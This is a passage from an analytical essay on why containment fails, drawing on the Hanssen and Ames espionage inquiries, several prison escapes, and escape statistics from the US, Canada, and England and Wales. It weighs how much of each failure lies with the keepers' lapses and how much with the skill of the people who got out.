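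The investigators blamed "longstanding systemic problems" for the fact that Hanssen spied undetected for so long. In 25 years the FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked him for a financial disclosure form. It checked his background again only once, in 1996, and left the warning signs from that check unresolved. From February 1995 he spent six years on assignment at the State Department, where nobody supervised him or wrote him a performance evaluation. When technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nothing went into his file.

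Hanssen got thousands of classified documents unrelated to his work from the FBI's case computer system. The system logged searches, as Justice Department regulations required, but the FBI checked the log only after an allegation against someone. Hanssen repeatedly searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. He would have struggled to explain those searches, and the investigators thought an audit would have singled him out.

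The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, led by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster, had already called the Hanssen case "possibly the worst intelligence disaster" in American history. According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), the commission was the first to identify the shortcomings that the Inspector General later described in more detail. Hanssen said that any clerk at the Bureau could have found such material on its computers.

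In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and he told a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later remembered the conversation differently, but the Inspector General's team believed the supervisor had heard enough to follow up. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on.

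The FBI lost most of its important Soviet sources in the mid-1980s. In 1987 a task force reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but it also found document controls so poor that it could not work out who had known about the two most important sources. In the 1990s the FBI put enormous resources into finding a spy who was reportedly more damaging than any yet caught. It came to believe early on that he worked for the CIA, and it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer without opening even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

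The FBI's routine checks never led to Hanssen. In late 2000 it received information that identified him, in a file that it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer, according to most press accounts. It offered Hanssen an attractive job at headquarters, where it could watch him, and found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him. It arrested him six days later, about three months after receiving the information. Largely the same keepers had missed him for two decades, but they had little trouble catching him once they knew whom to watch.

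### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

Aldrich Ames worked for the CIA for 31 years and spied for the KGB from April 1985 until his arrest in February 1994. In 1985 he headed the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, and he gave the KGB the names of nearly all the Soviet sources he knew about, ten of whom died as a result.

Ames was, if anything, less careful than Hanssen. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes how he drank heavily, once left a briefcase of secret papers on a subway train, and missed a meeting with his handler because he went to Zurich instead of Vienna. He bought a $540,000 house in cash while earning less than $70,000 a year. On an official trip in 1993, he let his boss play games on a laptop that held classified cables and a file called "VLAD", the name of one of his KGB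 contacts.

The CIA had its first good lead more than four years before Ames's arrest. In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames and his wife well reported that he had become unusually rich and that her family was not wealthy. An investigator soon found that the couple's house had no mortgage and that Ames had made three large cash transactions. Then the investigator went on a two-month training course, and nobody took over the work. After returning, the investigator had to follow other leads that seemed more urgent.

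In April 1991 the CIA finally gave Ames a background check and a polygraph test. Several co-workers told the background investigator that he lived beyond his salary, and one said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, though he then took the remark back. The background check results arrived on the day of the polygraph, too late for the examiner to use. The polygraph indicated deception when Ames answered a question about hidden contacts with foreigners. The CIA asked him back four days later, and he passed with a different examiner. The pass and a thin report from Colombia that seemed to confirm his story about rich in-laws made the investigators less suspicious, and they put the inquiry on hold.

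By then the CIA and the FBI had set up a joint team to explain the losses of 1985 and 1986. In 1992 the team asked banks for Ames's records and found about $1.5 million in transfers and cash deposits that could not have come from his salary. Many of the deposits matched the dates of his meetings with a Soviet official. The FBI took over in 1993, tapped his telephone, searched his rubbish and house, and arrested him.

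The keepers caught Ames themselves, which they had not managed with Hanssen. The committee credited a small group of CIA and FBI staff, some of whom had worked on the problem for almost nine years, but found "gross negligence" in the environment that had let Ames operate. The routine checks did more harm than good. The background check collected the right facts, but a security officer decided that they raised no counterintelligence concerns, and the polygraph diverted suspicion from him.

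In the Hanssen case, the Inspector General counted the absence of polygraph tests among the FBI's serious lapses, but Ames passed two while spying, in 1986 and 1991. Polygraph examiners later argued that those sessions were invalid because the examiners had been too friendly, so Ames had no fear of being caught. Perhaps better-run tests would have worked. Still, the lack of polygraphs deserves less weight than the unread computer log or the missing financial forms. Money exposed Ames, and Hanssen told the investigators that a serious financial disclosure rule would have deterred him more than any other measure.

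Hanssen also said that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy has reasons to blame his employer, but the claim is plausible. If it is true, visible checks affect how many people try to spy. The openings model omits this effect because it assumes that keepers affect only whether an attempt succeeds.

### Help from Moscow

The KGB's efforts to mislead the CIA about Ames fit badly with a verdict of negligence. The KGB had arrested or executed so many of the CIA's sources that the CIA was bound to look for a traitor, and the deception began in October 1985. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the KGB spread word that the CIA defector Edward Lee Howard was mainly to blame. It also used captured sources to make it seem that they were alive and well. In 1988 a KGB officer told the CIA that five of the lost cases had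 failed because of poor technique, and investigators spent time on that story for the next two years.

By late 1986, CIA staff recognised that these tricks might form a pattern. They saw through some of them but came no closer to concluding that the KGB was protecting someone inside the agency. Ames had only modest skill and was careless enough to go to Zurich by mistake, but the support of a first-rate intelligence service made him a more capable opponent than he would have been alone.

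Luck also helped Ames. In December 1986 a Marine guard at the Vienna embassy confessed to a relationship with the KGB during his earlier posting in Moscow, and for months investigators wondered whether he had let Soviet agents into the Moscow embassy. In 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported another supposed traitor, but he seems to have made the story up for money or to advance his career. Neither diversion reflected Ames's ability, and it would be harsh to blame his keepers for either.

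### Four hundred bed checks

A prison escape is a simpler event for an inquiry to explain than an undetected spy. On 6 June 2015, Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted of murder, escaped from the maximum-security Clinton Correctional Facility in Dannemora, New York. They cut through the backs of their cells, went through tunnels under the prison and came up through a manhole in the village. Officers killed Matt and recaptured Sweat three weeks later.

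New York's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published her findings a year after the escape. According to Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* (2016), she found that Sweat spent about 85 nights out of his cell working on the route. Officers should have made more than 400 bed checks on those nights, and any one of them could have ended the plan. Night counts and cell searches were cursory, and officers at the front gate did not search employees' bags. The Associated Press' *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout* lists "chronic staff complacency" among her main conclusions. Sweat told investigators that night-shift officers were asleep while he cut, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New details of David Sweat escape* (2015).

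The bed checks must have been bad. If each check had even a one per cent chance of revealing an empty bed, independently of the others, Sweat's chance of getting past 400 of them would have been 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 2 per cent. Either the officers were hardly checking at all, or a single trick, such as a convincing shape under a blanket, fooled every one of them. If it was a trick, the 400 checks protected the prison no better than one, and an officer who insisted on seeing skin or movement would have discovered it.

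The two men also had help from prison staff. Joyce Mitchell, who supervised the prison tailor shop, smuggled in hacksaw blades hidden in frozen meat, which an officer, Gene Palmer, carried inside without knowing what it contained. Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general's report blasts* (2016) adds that Palmer had accepted paintings from Matt and done favours for him, including bringing him pliers and a screwdriver. Prison officials had already received allegations of an improper relationship between Mitchell and Sweat but failed to act on them.

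Inside help reflects the prisoners' skill as well as the keepers' failures. Mitchell and Palmer broke rules, and a bag search might have found the blades. But Matt and Sweat had worked on members of staff until these two were bringing in tools, and for a prisoner, winning people over is a skill, much like picking a lock. Sweat then worked patiently, going down into the tunnels night after night and returning to his cell before morning. Mitchell was supposed to collect them in a car but never came, so they set off on foot.

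Courthouse News reports that this was the first escape in the prison's 150-year history, though the lapses were longstanding. Many other prisoners must have slept through careless counts and worked under staff whose bags nobody searched, yet they did not escape. Most of them may never have wanted to try. But carelessness alone did not lead to escapes at any noticeable rate, so something about Matt and Sweat also made a difference.

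### New Orleans and Arkansas, May 2025

On 16 May 2025, ten men escaped from the Orleans Justice Center, the New Orleans jail, through a hole behind a toilet. The sheriff, Susan Hutson, said defective cell locks had let them reach it. The jail was short of staff, and the only person watching the men's unit had gone to get food. Staff did not discover the escape until a morning count more than seven hours later. The authorities charged a maintenance worker with helping the men by turning off the water to the cell, but his lawyer said he knew nothing of a plan.

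Hutson had been asking for money to repair the locks, so the fault was already known. She also had a reason to emphasize locks and budgets, because others controlled much of the funding while her own office ran the inmate counts. Faulty locks and understaffing are keeper failures if "the keeper" includes the city that paid for the jail, but an individual guard could have followed every rule and still faced both. The escapers' main contribution was to notice the bad locks and coordinate ten people without anyone giving them away.

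Nine days later, Grant Hardin, a former police chief serving sentences for murder and rape, walked out of a mostly medium-security prison in Calico Rock, Arkansas. He had made a passable officer's uniform from prison materials, and an officer opened the gate for him without checking who he was. The corrections department's review found that a kitchen employee had let him onto a loading dock unsupervised. The department dismissed that employee and the gate officer. The review also found that officials had classified Hardin wrongly and should not have held him at that prison.

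Hardin had planned his escape for about six months, and he knew from his old job how an officer looks and behaves. Another prisoner in the same costume might have been less convincing. Yet checking his identity card would have stopped Hardin, and so would correct classification, which is meant to put prisoners like him behind stronger barriers. Matching security to the prisoner works only if the keepers judge correctly whom they are holding.

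None of the escapers in the three prison cases beat a barrier that was working as intended. Each escape also depended on someone who recognised the weakness and prepared to exploit it, over several months at Dannemora and in Arkansas. Because each escape had both causes, the share attributed to faulty barriers and the share attributed to preparation add up to more than 100 per cent.

### What investigators look for

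Inquiries have a built-in tendency to blame keepers, starting with the question they must answer. After Hanssen's arrest, the Senate committee and the Attorney General asked the Inspector General to review "the FBI's performance". In the Ames case, the committee asked, "What had gone wrong?" Senators also requested the CIA Inspector General's inquiry shortly after Ames's arrest, according to the preface to his abstract. An investigator given such a task will list the organisation's mistakes. After Dannemora, New York's governor asked more broadly about "all factors potentially involved", but an inspector general oversees public bodies and so has little to recommend about the prisoners' ingenuity.

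Focusing on the keepers' procedures is sensible for preventing the next escape, because governments can change procedures but not who wants to get out, though it is a poor way to measure how the capability of the contained affects containment. All 21 recommendations in the Hanssen report concern the keepers, and the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), again measured the FBI's behaviour.

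Investigators also know the outcome of the events they review. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some groups that one of these had happened, naming a different one to each group, and asked how likely each of the four had been beforehand. People gave higher odds to the outcome they had been told was true. When he asked them to answer as though they did not know the outcome, that knowledge still influenced their answers.

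Ames's house and Jaguar were weaker evidence before his arrest than they seem now. In 1988, the CIA investigated another employee in his division who had trouble with polygraph tests and spent far more than a CIA salary, and it took a year to establish that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The investigator who then received the tip about Ames had just seen very similar signs turn out to be innocent. In another search, the same investigator had found ten suspects among 90 people and complained of "so many problem personalities" that "no one stands out". The joint team of 1991 began with 198 employees who had known about the betrayed sources, and picked 29 for closer attention. Suspicious signs are easy to find in a group like that, and nearly all of them point to the wrong person, as when the FBI pursued an innocent man for years.

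A simple way to limit hindsight is to count a lapse only if it broke a rule, or ignored a warning, that was already on record. On this test the CIA's slowness to see through the KGB's tricks drops out, and so does the FBI's initial choice of suspect, which even the Inspector General called understandable. Much remains:

- The FBI left its computer logs unread although regulations required audits, and earlier reviews had already criticised the system's security.
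- The CIA ignored its own rule on relationships with foreign sources when Ames became involved with the Colombian woman he later married.
- Officers at Dannemora skipped the required bed checks, and their superiors took no proper action on the reports about Mitchell.

So the finding that keepers failed does not depend on hindsight, at least in these cases. But showing that their failures explain the escapes would require a comparison that no inquiry makes.

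### The cases nobody investigates

Proper night counts surely help prevent escapes, but nobody can learn how much by looking only at prisons where someone has escaped. In a hypothetical group of 100 prisons, 90 skip their night counts. Over ten years, one in ten prisons has an escape, whether or not it counts properly, so nine escapes are from prisons that skip counts and one is from a prison that doesn't. Inquiries would condemn the skipped counts in those nine cases, even though counting made no difference in this example.

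New York provided a small part of the missing comparison. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that, three years after the Dannemora escape, Scott found that lapses had continued at Clinton and at other prisons in the state. Carelessness is evidently common in prisons without a famous escape. It may be a condition that most escapes need, without being much help in predicting where the next one will happen.

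Inquiries also don't study the clever prisoner whose plan failed because an officer did look under the blanket, or the gifted employee who considered selling secrets but judged the checks too strict. If there are many such people, good keepers can contain capable prisoners and spies, and inquiries miss the evidence.

But the gap can also hide evidence that capability matters, because investigators can write about a spy only after someone has identified him. Hanssen was an average student in college. Ames graduated with a B-minus average, and a CIA psychological assessment found him poorly suited to recruiting agents. If a brilliant spy worked in either service at the same time and retired with honours, never having come under suspicion, his case is missing from the record. The same limit applies to data from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, on the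 education, jobs and length of service of known American spies since 1947. Even if most identified spies were mediocre, that might not be true of spies in general.

Foreign intelligence services' archives could help settle this, since the services know who their spies are even if nobody catches them. In 1990 the CIA sent the Ames investigator to Europe to check the newly opened East German intelligence files for information about recruits inside the agency. A full comparison of the spies in such files with those their employers caught would be more useful than another inquiry into a single traitor.

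### What Hanssen knew about his keepers

The evidence is overwhelming that Hanssen was no master spy in cleverness or craft, but it shows less about his overall capability. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General acknowledges that he used his knowledge of the FBI's counterintelligence practices and its poor internal security to his advantage. Knowledge of the barriers is part of the capability gap, and Hanssen knew far more about them than an ordinary employee did.

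It helped him at several decisive moments. In December 1991 he broke off contact with the KGB. He told investigators he had felt guilty, but they were sceptical, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and the CIA had just begun a new search for spies. After his reckless approach to the Russian officer in 1993, he followed the resulting investigation on the FBI's computers. In 1999 he came across the secret search for the spy who turned out to be him, and learned within a day that investigators suspected somebody else. Without this information, an equally careless spy would have had to guess when to stop.

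Ames had a similar advantage. His job in 1985 was to judge whether Soviet sources were genuine or had been exposed, so he understood how the CIA would investigate the losses he caused. After returning from Rome in 1989, he offered to set up a group to review every Soviet case for signs of trouble.

Hanssen's keepers gave him much of this advantage. The FBI could have restricted files on spy investigations to the people working on them, and Hanssen would then have known as little about those investigations as anyone else. A keeper can therefore narrow the gap in knowledge by controlling what the contained party sees, which is usually easier than becoming smarter. But restricting files would not have removed what Hanssen knew about the FBI's habits from working there for 25 years.

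## Prison statistics: who gets out, and from where

Governments order inquiries into the few escapes that shock the public, but most of the others are unlike Dannemora. Prison Legal News reported a survey that counted more than 15,000 escapes from American prison systems in two years around 1990. Most of those prisoners had left minimum or community custody, where little kept them in.

### Escapes without a wall

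The United States keeps no standard national record of prison escapes, so Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, combined national surveys for 1988 to 1998 with 88 newspaper accounts of escapes. He estimated that about 1.4 per cent of prisoners escaped each year and about 3 per cent at some point in their term. Minimum-security facilities accounted for 88.5 per cent of the escapes. If that share applies to the annual rate, about one in 600 prisoners escaped from a more secure facility each year.

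Many of the rest were *walk-aways*. *Literature Review on the Factors Related to Escape from Correctional Institutions*, written by Sturrock, Porporino and Johnston for Canada's prison service, uses the word for not coming back from day parole or outside work, or leaving a place that has no fence or alarm around it. Such places operate largely without security officers, because the people in them are usually close to release and the prison service does not expect them to run.

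Walk-aways make up most of the escapes in almost any overall escape rate. In Washington State, according to Prison Legal News, 148 of 7,905 prisoners escaped in 1989, or about one in 50. Of these, 89 left work release and 36 left minimum custody, while only three got out of medium or maximum security. In 1990 it was one prisoner out of 145. So a state can raise its escape rate just by putting more prisoners on work release, even if its walls, officers and prisoners stay the same.

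Recent federal cases look much the same. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Federal Escape Offenses* (2023) covers 1,458 people whom federal courts sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 for escaping or trying to escape. Of these, 89 per cent had left a halfway house or never reported to one, and 3.8 per cent had been in a secure facility with a perimeter fence. Courts increased the offence level for using or threatening force in only 15 cases.

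Jeff Mellow of John Jay College and his co-authors studied how people escape, using data on 611 people who got out in 503 incidents at 398 facilities in 2009. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, many of these escapes were opportunistic, and any plans were often not very complex. Some prisoners left after a setback such as being refused parole or facing a new charge. Peterson (2024), in *Catch 'em if you can*, studied 610 escapees, apparently from the same data, and found that more than 91 per cent were back in custody within a year. Very few stayed out for more than a few days.

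Peterson found that people who walked away from non-secure facilities were less likely to be recaptured, and stayed out longer, than those who escaped from secure ones, probably because police search harder for someone who has broken out. Among the federal escapees, those caught through a concerted search had been out for a median of less than a month, compared with about two months for those arrested in routine police work or for a new crime. Time at large therefore depends heavily on how hard the keepers search, which makes it a poor measure of the prisoner's skill.

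### England and Wales in the year to March 2026

The prison and probation service for England and Wales (HMPPS, 2026) classifies departures by the security the prisoner had to overcome. The ten men who escaped from the New Orleans jail in 2025 would belong in the first row of this table.

| Kind of departure | Number | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from inside a closed prison | 0 | The secure perimeter |
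| Escape from an escort | 14 | Escorting staff, a vehicle, a court or a hospital |
| Abscond from an open prison | 78 | No physical barrier |
| Failure to return from temporary release | 51 | Nothing, since the prisoner was already out |
| Release in error | 192 | Nothing, since staff let the prisoner go |

Fourteen of these 335 departures, about 4 per cent, were escapes, and all 14 prisoners escaped while under escort outside prison. Eleven escaped from private contractors, who made 589,420 escort journeys in the year, a rate of about one escape per 54,000 journeys. The other three escaped from the prison service's own escorts.

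The zero in the first row may mean that the walls would have stopped even the most capable prisoners in the country, or that hardly anyone capable of getting out tried. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of serious attempts, including the failures.

In open prisons, prisoners serving time for theft absconded at a rate of 112 per 1,000, and those serving time for robbery at 41 per 1,000. Leaving an open prison takes hardly any skill, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain why thieves absconded almost three times as often. They presumably have stronger reasons to leave, or less to lose. Groups of prisoners can therefore differ greatly in how often they get out even when they are equally capable.

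### Released by mistake

Releases in error are close to a pure measure of keeper failure, because by definition the prisoner did nothing deliberate to cause them. There were 192 in the latest year, compared with 258 in the equivalent count a year earlier. HMPPS has since added 54 late discoveries to the earlier figure, bringing it to 312. If late discoveries raise the latest figure by the same proportion, it will reach about 232.

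The typical mistake is clerical. HMPPS gives the examples of a lost warrant, a miscalculated sentence and a recall notice that nobody acted on. Dame Lynne Owens's review for the government, *Independent Review into Releases in Error* (2026), identifies four main issues: miscalculated sentences, missed information, incorrectly recorded outcomes and mistaken identity.

Her review began with the case of Hadush Kebatu, who was serving 12 months for sexual offences in Chelmsford prison. On 24 October 2025 a transport company was due to take him to an immigration removal centre. The governor had approved his removal a month earlier, and an immigration officer had served him with a deportation order. That morning an officer put him in the holding cell normally used for deportations, but the prison then released him instead. Its reception area had the minimum number of officers that day but too few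 supervisors. Only one was available, from 6:30 to 7:45 in the morning.

Owens calls releases in error "simply one symptom of a broken system". She blames a lack of strategic vision, coherent policy and funding, and defends the staff who manage the risk day to day. She thinks the system has probably accepted the risk, or at least knowingly tolerated it. On her account, the keepers at fault include the people who set policy and budgets, as with the broken locks in New Orleans.

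Adding the 192 mistaken releases to the 14 escapes does not show that keepers cause at least 93 per cent of breakouts. The release figures leave out every prisoner who helped to bring about the error, so they can't show whether capable prisoners are better at getting out. Some of those released may not have known about the mistake. Unlike escapes, mistaken releases depend on how many people prisons discharge, how complicated their sentences are and how well the records work, so HMPPS could halve its clerical mistakes without making escape harder.

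Judging by the figures, prisons seem to have more weaknesses in their paperwork than in their perimeters. A prisoner who is good at deceiving officials might therefore have a better chance of getting out than one who is good at climbing, though a prisoner who deliberately caused a mistaken release would not count as released in error.

### Are escapees more able than other prisoners?

For decades researchers have compared escapees with prisoners who stayed, and some have looked at intelligence. *Escape from Custody* (Holt, 1974), a study for the California Department of Corrections, summarizes six comparisons of intelligence. One found escapees less intelligent than other prisoners, three found no significant difference, and two found escapees above average. None systematically controlled for other important differences between the groups, and Holt thought this probably explained the conflicting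 results. One of the six studied a training school for boys and another studied psychiatric patients, so they are hardly repeated tests of the same thing.

The evidence on education is also unclear. Sturrock and colleagues cite two studies in which escapees had more secondary schooling than other prisoners. In *The Predictive Efficiency of Certain Factors in Selecting Prisoners for Trusty Status*, a thesis on choosing Michigan prisoners for positions of trust, Miller found education to be of little or no significance.

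In the federal figures, such a comparison can easily go wrong if it ignores citizenship. Of the people sentenced for escape, 34 per cent had not finished high school, against 28 per cent of the other US citizens sentenced in federal courts. When non-citizens are included, the figure for the others rises to 47 per cent, which makes the escapees look better educated. Non-citizens made up 42 per cent of the others but only 2 per cent of the escapees. The escapees were less likely to have attended college than either comparison group.

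Pacific Standard's *Can Prisons Predict Which Inmates Will Try to Escape?* describes a 1977 study of women in an Iowa prison. The escapees tended to be younger and to have longer sentences, and they were more likely to describe themselves as impulsive, manipulative and active. Being manipulative could help a prisoner recruit staff, as Matt and Sweat did, but impulsiveness doesn't help with a plan that takes months.

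Most escapes seem to involve no careful plan. *Escapes from Federal Custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021* (McKendy, Biro and colleagues, 2023) reviews the records of all 56 people who escaped from Canadian federal prisons in those four years. A few had prepared carefully, with tools, outside help or a way to delay discovery. Others left soon after bad news, such as a family crisis or an unwanted transfer, and in 41 per cent of cases the files gave no motive. But 89 per cent of the escapees were in minimum security, where planning makes little difference. Three were in medium security and three in maximum, too few to show what it takes to get out of either.

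There is no good evidence on whether escapees are cleverer than other prisoners. Most of the escapees researchers have studied needed very little ability to escape. Even a perfect study of prisoners would cover only a limited range of intelligence, since no prisoner is far more intelligent than the guards.

### People who escape more than once

Earlier escapes predict later ones much more consistently. Sturrock and colleagues list nine studies with this result, and Holt's is one of the more careful. For each prisoner who escaped between January 1971 and June 1972, Holt used the prisoner at the same facility with the next higher prison number as a control. California assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so the two had entered the system at about the same time.

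Among men in minimum custody, 38 per cent of the escapees had escaped before, against 17 per cent of the controls. In medium-custody institutions the figures were 51 and 25 per cent. In both settings, the odds of having an earlier escape on record were therefore about three times as high for escapees as for controls. Holt also compared men of the same race, and the difference remained for white and Mexican-American prisoners. Too few black prisoners had escaped or had an earlier escape on record for him to tell whether it held for them.

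Men with an earlier escape had about three times the odds of escaping that other men had, but a prediction that any one of them would escape would usually have been wrong. About a tenth of the men in California's conservation camps escaped during the study period. Combined with Holt's figures for the camps, this rate implies that about 19 per cent of the men with an earlier escape got away, compared with 8 per cent of the men without one.

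A few prisoners escaped repeatedly. In the camps, 15 per cent of escapees had escaped at least twice before, compared with 3 per cent of controls. Holt also removed 25 duplicate cases because the same prisoner had escaped twice within the 18 months. But 60 per cent of the camp escapees had no earlier escape on record, so habitual escapers do not account for most of the total.

Other evidence is weaker. The Canadian files show a history of escape, or of being unlawfully at large, in 57 per cent of cases, but McKendy and colleagues had no comparison group. Miller's Michigan thesis found that previous escapes, like education, had little or no significance. In the Sentencing Commission's federal data, 26.5 per cent of people sentenced for escape had an earlier conviction for escape or flight, against 10.6 per cent of other sentenced citizens. This is weaker support for Holt than it appears, because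 an earlier escape may partly be a sign of a long criminal record. Escapees were also about two and a half times as likely to have an earlier robbery conviction, and more than twice as likely to have one for a weapons offence.

Still, Holt's comparisons within the same facilities show that escape depends on the prisoner as well as the keeper. Men in the same camp, under the same officers, had different chances of escaping, and their pasts helped predict who would escape. But this may reflect a habit of escaping rather than skill at it.

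Holt's other findings suggest that motive explains much of the pattern. He found no type of earlier escape that predicted later escapes clearly better than the rest. If men carried a skill from one escape to the next, a breakout from a secure institution should be a better predictor than a walk-away from a hospital or a camp. Even in the medium-custody institutions, most escapees left from work details outside the gun towers, and few got through the perimeter.

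The prospect of getting away probably matters too. Black prisoners made up about a third of the controls at each place Holt studied, but only 4 or 5 per cent of escapees from camps in northern and central California. The share was 11 per cent in the southern camps, some of which were near cities with more black residents, and 21 per cent at the California Institution for Men, ten minutes from a large black population in Pomona. Holt thought location partly explained the difference, since a black fugitive was easy to spot in a rural white area. If so, the difference depended much more on who lived near the prison than on the prisoners' ability.

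Peterson says in The Prison Society's *What's driving the increase in prison escapes* (2023) that escapes are "a product of two things: motivation and opportunity". He was commenting on a year in which Pennsylvania's county jails had more escapes than in the previous six years combined. The inmates had surely not become that much more capable in a year. Motivation and opportunity may fully explain walk-aways, but I would add ability for maximum-security prisons, where many prisoners have a motive and very few find a way out.

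### When security follows the prisoner

Prison services match security to the prisoner's assessed risk, so an escape can put him behind stronger barriers. In Canada, every minimum- or medium-security prisoner who escaped and returned to federal custody was given a higher security level. A prisoner who has escaped therefore faces a harder task next time, and records of repeat escapes will understate what he could have done behind the old barriers.

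The openings model shows how far this can distort a comparison. As before, an ordinary prisoner has a 1 per cent chance per opening and a skilled one has a 10 per cent chance. A strong prison has one opening and a weak prison has 20.

| | Ordinary prisoner | Skilled prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prison, 1 opening | 1% | 10% |
| Weak prison, 20 openings | 18% | 88% |

In either prison, a skilled prisoner is much more likely to escape than an ordinary one. But if the keepers send every skilled prisoner to the strong prison and every ordinary one to the weak prison, the records will cover only two of the four combinations of prisoner and prison. A researcher who compared the escape rates in those records, 10 per cent for skilled prisoners and 18 per cent for ordinary ones, would wrongly conclude that skill makes escape less likely.

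Real prison systems sort people less neatly, but the same problem arises. In England and Wales, no prisoner in Category A, the highest security category, escaped in the latest year, and only two have escaped in 29 years. That record doesn't mean Category A prisoners are less capable than the people who walk out of open prisons.

When a prison system sends the prisoners it trusts most to its least secure sites, comparing escape rates between sites understates the effect of barriers. In 1972 California's conservation camps had nearly 14 escapes per 100 prisoners, compared with 1.5 for its men's institutions taken together. The department chose men for the camps partly because it trusted them to stay, so the gap would probably have been wider if it had chosen them at random.

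Holt compared men at the same facility, which removes much of the distortion but not all of it. Within a medium-custody institution, staff decided who could work outside the towers, where most of the escapes happened. If they kept known escapers inside, those men had fewer chances to leave, and Holt's threefold difference in odds is an underestimate.

Sorting mistakes are useful to researchers because they produce combinations of prisoner and security level that correct sorting would prevent. In 45 per cent of the Canadian escapes, officials had placed the prisoner at a lower security level than the assessment tool recommended. McKendy and colleagues do not give the share of such overrides among minimum-security prisoners who stayed, so it is unclear whether the tool was right and the officials were too lenient. If that share was also 45 per cent, the data would show no link between overrides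 and escape.

To separate the effect of prisoners' ability from the effect of the barriers around them, a prison service would need to measure ability on arrival, before anyone has tried to escape. It would also need to record the barriers and staffing each prisoner faced, and every serious escape attempt, including those that officers stopped. Researchers could then compare more and less able prisoners under the same security, looking separately at who tries to escape and who succeeds. To estimate the effect of barriers, they could compare prisoners whose security scores fall just either side of the cutoff between two security levels, because these prisoners are nearly alike but live behind different barriers.

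Escapes from secure prisons are so rare that several countries would probably have to pool many years of records to have enough cases to study. Getting data from England and Wales may not become easier, because HM Prison and Probation Service does not intend to publish its annual digest for 2026–27 and is still reviewing how it will release its prison security figures.

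## Before and after reform: what changed when keepers improved

In the mid-1990s the prison service in England and Wales tightened security across the whole system within a few years, while the prisoners stayed much the same. A large fall in escapes would suggest that better keeping can greatly improve containment. This comparison is rougher than a pooled study of many countries, but its results are already available.

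### Whitemoor and Parkhurst

On 9 September 1994, six prisoners escaped from the Special Security Unit, a separate prison inside Whitemoor prison in Cambridgeshire. Five belonged to the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, and the sixth had escaped from prison before. Seven officers were on duty for the unit's ten prisoners, and four of the officers were playing Scrabble. The escapees shot and wounded an officer on the way out, and police caught the last of them about an hour and a half later.

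Sir John Woodcock, a former Chief Inspector of Constabulary, investigated the Whitemoor prison escape and wrote the *Report of the enquiry into the escape of six prisoners* (1994). He found that staff ignored so many procedures that the escape "could have taken place on any day of the week", according to the London Review of Books' *The Escape from Whitemoor Prison on Friday, 9 September 1994*. Curtains and blinds hid the rooms where the prisoners probably made their equipment. The prisoners had so many boxes of belongings that staff did not finish the required searches. Whitemoor had suspended compulsory rub-down searches in 1992, after the IRA prisoners and their families objected, and officials and a minister passed the question back and forth for 17 months. The escapers had two handguns, and searchers later found a pound of explosive in a paintbox.

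The prisoners had helped to cause these keeper failures. Woodcock wrote that staff worked at close quarters with men whose organisation was prepared to attack officers' homes in Northern Ireland, so the men did not need to threaten anyone openly. Officers gave up days off to collect the prisoners' food orders from up to 25 miles away. In the openings model, capable prisoners had raised N as well as q by wearing down the staff who were supposed to keep N low.

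On 3 January 1995, two weeks after the government published Woodcock's report, three more men, two of them in Category A, escaped from Parkhurst, a high-security prison on the Isle of Wight. Police took five days to find them. General Sir John Learmont was already reviewing prison security, and the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, asked him to cover this escape too. Howard told Parliament that Learmont found staff had disregarded the service's own security manual (Hansard, 1995). According to *`Chapter of errors' led to Parkhurst escape* (Ward, 1995), the plan was not "new or ingenious", though the men had prepared for a long time and in detail.

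Parkhurst had enough staff, but paperwork took up most of its governor's attention. Howard said the prison had more staff per prisoner than any other *dispersal* prison. These are the few high-security prisons among which the service spreads its most dangerous inmates. Jack Straw, then the opposition's spokesman, quoted Learmont's finding that the governor regularly spent more than 50 hours a week on paperwork, leaving two or three hours to walk around the prison.

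Earlier reforms had not prevented any of this. After an escape from Brixton prison in 1991, a minister announced the results of a judge's inquiry and a security audit of prisons with Category A inmates (CAIN, 1991). The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The Future of the Special Secure Units*, written while Woodcock was still investigating, reported that X-ray machines had been slow to arrive after Brixton. It warned that technology would not replace staff who notice when something is wrong. Whitemoor's X-ray equipment turned out to be ineffective.

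The reforms after 1994 went further. When Learmont checked Whitemoor within a year of Woodcock's report, he found a "sea change for the better", according to Hansard (1995). Howard removed the head of the prison service, Derek Lewis, on the day he published Learmont's report. In a letter printed in Hansard (1997), Lewis's successor, Richard Tilt, listed regular security audits, cameras, metal detectors, more searches, stronger perimeters and better training. The escape rate was the first of the service's performance indicators. By January 1999 Straw, by then Home Secretary, had accepted 118 of Learmont's 127 recommendations at least in part, according to Hansard (1999). He rejected a single fortress for the most dangerous prisoners because security in the existing Category A prisons had improved so much.

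### Did escapes fall because of the reforms?

| Year to March | Escapes from inside a prison | Escapes from an escort | Absconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 308 | 155 | – |
| 1993 | 237 | 152 | – |
| 1997 | 33 | 98 | 1,115 |
| 2000 | 30 | 67 | 907 |
| 2005 | 4 or fewer | 44 or more | 870 |
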